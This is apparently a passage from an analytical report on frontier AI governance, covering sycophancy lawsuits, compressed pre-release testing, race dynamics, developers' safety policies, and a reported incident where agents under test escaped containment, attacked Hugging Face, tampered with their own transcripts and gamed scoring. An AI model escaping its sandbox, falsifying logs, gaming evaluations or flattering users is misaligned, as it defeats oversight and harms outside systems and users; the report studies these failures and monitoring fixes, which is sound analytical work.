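These suits accuse OpenAI of making the chatbot sycophantic on purpose. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement", and cites the company's admission that the model had become overly supportive. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on OpenAI's public statements and otherwise on "information and belief", so it is a weak source on what happened inside the company. PPC Land's coverage of the complaint mentions a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT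 told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, since people often ask a chatbot to confirm something they have understood correctly.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

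The employees' accounts support only part of this accusation. They describe a company that gave a popular metric more weight than a warning, not one that planned to make people dependent. The accusation is harder to dismiss for decisions made after April 2025, because OpenAI already knew what user ratings could do to a model and Altman still asked for better use of them.

The internal records could show which description is right. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a group of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. OpenAI said that it took their concerns seriously, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The most useful documents would be the A/B results for HH, the messages in the Slack channel, and any notes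 by the person who approved the launch.

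## Less time to test frontier models before release

Many of the people who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release say they have far less time for it than they had in 2023. Developers test before release because withdrawing a model is less useful once it has helped someone make a nerve agent or break into a company's network, since that person keeps what they have learned. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 ChatGPT update, by contrast, the flattery it had caused stopped.

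### From six months to a few days

Testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in July The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

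In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had days to evaluate the o3 model, and the Financial Times's sources believed OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

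The complaint now extends beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers of frontier models say they get days for testing instead of the weeks they used to get.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, while o3 came out within months of the model before it, and a smaller step may need less testing. Most of the sources are also anonymous testers, who, like staff in any department, have reason to want more time for their work. But reports from three different years support the same conclusion, and OpenAI has defended the length of its tests without denying that they are short. Developers could settle the matter by stating in each system card how many days each tester had and which version of the model they tested.

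### What fits into a week

In a week, a prepared team can run its automated question sets, send the model thousands of harmful requests, and compare the results with those of the previous model. That is probably enough to catch a large increase in a danger the team already knows how to measure.

Short testing periods don't leave enough time for slower work. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, testers may need to fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised material such as virology papers. This takes custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. The newspaper also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

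Studies with human participants take even longer. In explaining a revision of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. The results do not prove that the risk is high either, so Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. However, such studies take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish.

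Hurrying also lowers the quality of the tests. Anthropic's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted finishing one round three days late and said the delay had improved the results. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts at a task. The company then lengthened the interval to six months. It had an interest in defending the looser rule, but it also had full access to its models, which outsiders seldom get.

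The fewer attempts a tester makes, the more likely they are to miss something a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular cyberattack on one attempt in 20. A tester with time for five attempts will see no success 77% of the time, while an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one.

Testers with a deadline often start on an unfinished version of the model, called a checkpoint. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, for example, includes results for a "near-final" checkpoint, with a warning that the released model's scores may differ. A former technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

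How much this matters depends on the test. A few more weeks of refinement are unlikely to teach a model much new chemistry but can easily change which requests it refuses, so an early checkpoint is a reasonable guide to its knowledge but a poor one to its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report both what a model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. The researchers tested four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests for help. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with under 15%.

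### System cards that arrive after the model

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a system card and published one on 16 April. By early April, anyone could use the model free of charge. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card that month, Google replied that it considered the release experimental, had already done safety testing and red teaming, and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

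If Google had finished its tests by launch, the late card did not harm the testing. But during those three weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested thoroughly and was slow to write it up, or was still testing. A company can also easily call any release "experimental". OpenAI did something similar when it launched Deep Research, a research tool built on o3. Bowen and colleagues note that OpenAI rated the model a medium risk and promised a system card later.

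A team that must publish test results on launch day has to run the tests before then. If the model card can be published later, a product manager under pressure can cut the last week of testing without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Testing by permission

Outside evaluators are the closest thing frontier models have to independent validation, but developers set the conditions for their work. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited.

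Several groups of testers often have to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so a group may use up its requests before its testing period ends. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model would have to find serious unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that he would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

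Evaluators depend on developers for access to models, which can affect what they publish. An evaluator that finds thin evidence of a worrying problem two days before a launch may lose access to the next model if it raises the alarm and is wrong. If it stays quiet, few people will ever learn that it had noticed, even if the problem is real. Axios gives no example of a developer cutting off an evaluator over a harsh report, but the possibility alone could make an evaluator cautious.

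Anthropic has tried to deal with this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which says that outside reviewers of its risk reports should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Reviewers get a nearly complete copy of the report and 30 days to comment, and they may publish their criticism. These terms are much better than those Chan describes. But the policy requires a review only when the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, separately from most launches, so a bad review would not necessarily delay a release.

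Some evaluators think testing just before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to explain why developers who all fear a disaster might still skimp on safety. In it, n teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus s, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

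A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains it s × e × d/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is d/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

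s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

With µ set to 1, this gives:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

More surprisingly, information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team can see how capable both are. The leader's safety level then equals its capability lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so it takes less care when its lead is smaller. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where developers can read each other's benchmark scores on launch day.

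The race model differs from real AI development in other ways. It has one race with one winner, while real developers release something every few months and several can make money at once. It has no customers who leave after a scandal, and no courts or regulators. It also treats safety work only as a delay, although tests sometimes find bugs that would have hurt sales. Most importantly for testing, the teams in the race model know exactly what risk they are taking. A company that cuts its tests from a month to a week may not make its AI system any more dangerous, but it knows less about the danger and will find it easier to believe that the launch is fine.

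The model explains why good intentions may not be enough. Every participant in it takes disasters seriously and would prefer that everyone took full precautions.

### What the companies' rules say about rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have added provisions about competitors to their safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

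OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI itself would judge whether each condition was met, except for the public announcement. That condition has some force, because a company will be more reluctant to lower its standards if it has to announce it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

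Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the second list if other companies don't.

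Anthropic gives several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone. It also argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME, in a passage that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

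The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do and apply only to models that can largely automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
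| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race against a rival with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first row is close to what the race model predicts, since the leader works on safety until it has used up its lead. The model predicts the deepest cuts to safety in the last row, where Anthropic mainly promises openness. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, it must explain this in a risk report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

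Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when only one team promises to be careful, but their assumptions imply that the promise reduces the risk of disaster, much more with two teams than with five. Suppose two teams have no information about capability, µ and e are both 1, and one team credibly promises full safety. The other no longer needs to cut safety as much to win, so it raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and even the team that made the promise is better off than before. With five teams, the careful team almost never wins, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75% because the other four still race each other.

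So Anthropic's argument is stronger when many companies are competing than when only two are, and frontier AI looks more like the first case. But outsiders have lost a clear standard to hold the company to. Under the old policy, an employee or a journalist could ask whether the safeguards were in place. Now they may also have to know how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful its rivals are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

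### Automated tests and real delays

OpenAI has responded to complaints about testing time by saying that a day of testing now achieves more. It has built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases, and experts still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in 2025 that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

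Automation can make up for some of the lost testing time. A program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, which would have taken a team of people weeks. But automation helps less with laboratory trials, or with dangers nobody has written a test for yet. Existing tests are also becoming less useful. Many frontier models now score highly on routine cybersecurity benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguish between them, and Chan says that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are taking one. Testers therefore have to spend time checking whether a good result is real.

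Companies have sometimes delayed releases, however. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed that it had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety.

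OpenAI's framework required a pause at the Critical level, so in this case an evaluation did hold up a model, and the delay was costly but short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and was releasing the model within days. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which had embarrassed the company a few weeks earlier, although OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack.

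Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees feared executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

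### Delaying together

If every team in the race model took full precautions, no team would lose its place in the race and there would be no disasters. But each team could gain by cheating. With two teams at full safety and an enmity of 1, a team that secretly lowered its safety level to 0.82 would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. Because the gain is small, a modest chance of getting caught might deter cheating, but only if someone can check the teams' precautions.

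Several proposals of this kind appeared in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he also wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and governments enforcing them. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would move the check earlier, as Hobbhahn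 wants, and leave a record for auditors.

The most specific proposal came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and that lets the government block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

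That wait would restrict a company's own use of the model but would not necessarily delay its public release. It would give testers about nine to thirteen weeks before the model could influence its successor. They could fine-tune the model and follow up odd results, though they probably could not finish a laboratory trial. Because the law would bind every developer it covered, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

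A voluntary agreement to delay releases could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. There is good reason for suspicion, since a joint delay would also spare the companies an expensive race at their customers' expense. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work could proceed without one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

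A wait required by statute would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement with each other. It would not satisfy David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. Lawmakers could partly address his objection by exempting small developers. They would also have to define a "much stronger" model, and Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that tests often won't show whether a model qualifies.

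## OpenAI's internal tests and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

More time for testing helps little if nobody monitors the tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

The test was part of OpenAI's safety work. The company measures how well its models can find and exploit security flaws so that it can decide which safeguards they need before release. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, staff run these tests with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. The test environment and the people monitoring it are then the main protection for outside systems.

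Most of the known facts about OpenAI's decisions come from the company's own reports. Employees have given The New York Times a less flattering account, and California has made further allegations in a lawsuit.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The warning is well documented because the Times saw the employees' messages raising these concerns. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures is based on the accounts of the employees, who are anonymous.

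OpenAI acknowledges that its staff also saw signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
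| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
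| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | They told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

Hugging Face had ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents, a week before OpenAI knew that it was the source. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI staff connected it to the attack the next day, when they contacted Hugging Face about login credentials they had found and learned that both companies were tracing the same ones. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI says its own alert came first. On either account, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected them.

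OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Other AI executives soon demanded details, and the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI fixed one flaw after the July outage, but the agents got out again within days through another. Following up the May warning would probably have helped more, because the model that led the attack was still in training that spring, during the weeks when agents could already reach the internet and each other. OpenAI could have repaired the test environment and examined what the model was learning in it.

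### Haste or poor communication

The emails are the most direct evidence that release dates affected how OpenAI ran its tests. But the model that led the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so no launch depended on its test results. Deadlines could still have mattered indirectly, because a company that tests its products without close monitoring to save time will probably test its prototypes the same way.

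OpenAI's report supports a different explanation, that the people who needed certain information did not have it. The team that saw the problem in May and the leaders who dealt with the July outage had different information. OpenAI adds that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. An engineer who sees one AI agent leave a note for another may therefore be unsure which department to tell.

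The decision to resume testing on 7 July fits both explanations. Staff had closed the route they knew about, and they may also have been under pressure to get results. OpenAI describes the June decision in a single sentence and gives no reason for letting the test continue. A short note by the on-call staff, recording what they considered and who agreed, would be more useful here than many more network logs.

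Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

### The monitor that was not running

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another AI system reads this reasoning together with the model's actions and alerts staff to signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. Before July, OpenAI used such monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack.

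OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring system the company had by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This estimate has the same weakness as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. OpenAI studied the incident, improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, and then tested the monitor on the same incident. The result does not show how well the version available in early July would have performed, or how well the new version would handle an unfamiliar problem. Paging the security team would not have been enough by itself, because a security tool had already sent an alert on 27 June and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

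Even so, a cruder monitor might well have worked, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part on ethical grounds.

OpenAI had a reason to remove safeguards that would block an agent's actions, since they would have lowered the agent's score. That reason does not apply to a monitor, which could have read the agents' reasoning without interfering. OpenAI's explanation is that it had focused its monitoring on the coding agents its staff used and had given less attention to research. Monitoring also takes computing power and gives a research team no benefit in most weeks, so it is easy to leave out.

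OpenAI also had useful records that it had not examined closely enough. When it reviewed the training logs after the attack, it found that the research model had increasingly cheated by probing its surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses. Training had sometimes rewarded this. Similarly, Uber had video of its operators' behaviour, but managers rarely watched it.

The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible because the test's developers had mistakenly included flaws that nobody could exploit. Agents that got stuck kept trying by increasingly risky means, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among those 198. Checking the hardest tasks in advance might have removed much of the motive for cheating. But OpenAI could not just have deleted all 198, because a task that no earlier model has solved may show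 that a new model is more dangerous.

### New authority to stop a test

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, can use tools during training or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

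The most important change is probably that a test now stops after a severe alert unless someone has a good enough reason to continue it. In June, the test continued by default. An hour is also short compared with the day or more of warning that OpenAI thinks it would have had.

The new rule will be hard to follow if there are many false alarms. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If a test has 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000, staff would have 30 false alarms to investigate, which would take 15 hours at half an hour each. At one in 10,000, they would have three, which would take an hour and a half. People who face 30 false alarms in a test will start clearing them without much thought, particularly if a release is waiting. To detect this, someone would have to record every alert that staff cleared and why, then check a sample.

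OpenAI has also tightened isolation by requiring high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent escape. The company is specifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which might have helped in early July.

These measures have slowed research. OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, and in August it was restarting some research only slowly under the new controls. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a policy document would be, but the company accepted the slowdown only after a public attack, while several states were asking questions. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the plan, but the outside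 investigators did not.

### What METR could investigate

Investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents reasoned and did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used these records to establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

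The records also had gaps. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

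Some agents tampered with their own transcripts. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the reports don't make clear whether they do.

A company that tests AI agents therefore needs an audit trail that the agents cannot reach, recorded by something outside their environment. A log that reveals later changes, like the one Ojewale and colleagues built, would not be enough, because an agent could feed it false information from the start.

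Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received almost 1,200, selected by a broader search.

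METR has also set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, as The Decoder reports. It had some of that access in this case:

| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that led the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
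| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI cut off access to the research model after the attack, which was sensible for security but prevented the investigators from testing why the model behaved as it did.

Many transcripts were also far too long to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR warns that others probably remain. METR was also using a model that had taken part in the attack to help explain the attack. There may have been no better option in six days, but a later investigation could repeat the analysis with another company's model.

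OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but it admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Outside evaluators depend on developers' goodwill in the same way before a release.

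The report's limited scope matters more than its redactions. The investigators studied what the agents did, but they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not cover the sightings in May. The report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the managers. No independent investigator has published an account of why the test continued on 27 June, or checked whether the new monitor would have given a day's warning.

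Independent access still proved useful. OpenAI describes the agents as looking mainly for answers they could copy. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. A company that accepted only OpenAI's explanation might hide the answers better but do nothing to stop agents from fooling the scoring system.

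### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI later extended this kind of access to its safety work more generally. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes, discussions with employees and publication. Unlike METR's summer investigation, it covers safeguards and monitoring, which are the part of the July failure that most needs an outside check.

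In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of the pledge.

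The difference would have mattered in May, because an employee who hears about something strange can look into it, while an assessor with an agreed list of questions may never hear about it. For these assessments to act as a release gate, OpenAI would also have to wait for the results and hold back a model that did badly. Otherwise, they would be tracked evaluations done by unusually well-informed outsiders.

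### California's lawsuit

In August, the month after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. A nonprofit legal group also sued that month, alleging that OpenAI had known its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

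California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. The state makes these claims on "information and belief" and still has to prove them.

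OpenAI's own report supports the allegation that staff missed signs. The employees' emails, if the Times has described them correctly, support part of the allegation about speed. A culture of habitually putting growth first is much harder to prove, because one exchange with executives and one poor decision by on-call staff could also come from a company that misjudged a new kind of risk.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published a technical report and an independent one, and would keep working with the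 attorney general. But the independent report, by METR, did not examine the decisions that California is suing over.

OpenAI also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Those disclosures are a fair reason not to treat OpenAI as uniquely reckless, but they are not evidence against the charge that it carried on despite specific warnings.

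California is suing under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, although it also has an AI safety statute. It wants an injunction, repayment of losses, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total up to $400,000, about the value of the computing METR used in six days. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. An injunction restricting how OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect the company more.

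The case is still at an early stage. A week after filing it, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claim by then.

### More than 80 incidents

California says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the public has details of far fewer incidents. In September the company started a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended, and released six reports with it (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The two counts may not be comparable, because one report can describe several incidents, and a model can behave in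 a worrying way without anyone losing control of it.

To judge these figures, an outsider would need a list of all the incidents, with the date, the severity and what staff did about each. The 80 incidents are less alarming than they sound if most were agents opening a web page they should not have, but six reports are far too few if several resembled the July attack. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

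OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as a flaw that another company has not yet fixed. It could still publish the number of incidents at each severity level and give the rest to a regulator in confidence.

The total is also a poor measure of how safe a company's tests are, for the same reason that Tesla's crash reports are hard to compare with those of carmakers that collect less data. Suppose a laboratory monitors a fifth of its test runs and finds 20 incidents. If it then monitors every run and its agents behave as before, it will find about 100 and look five times worse. To avoid penalising companies for monitoring more, a regulator would have to ask how many runs a company carried out and what share it monitored, as well as how many incidents it found.

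## Independent model validation in banks

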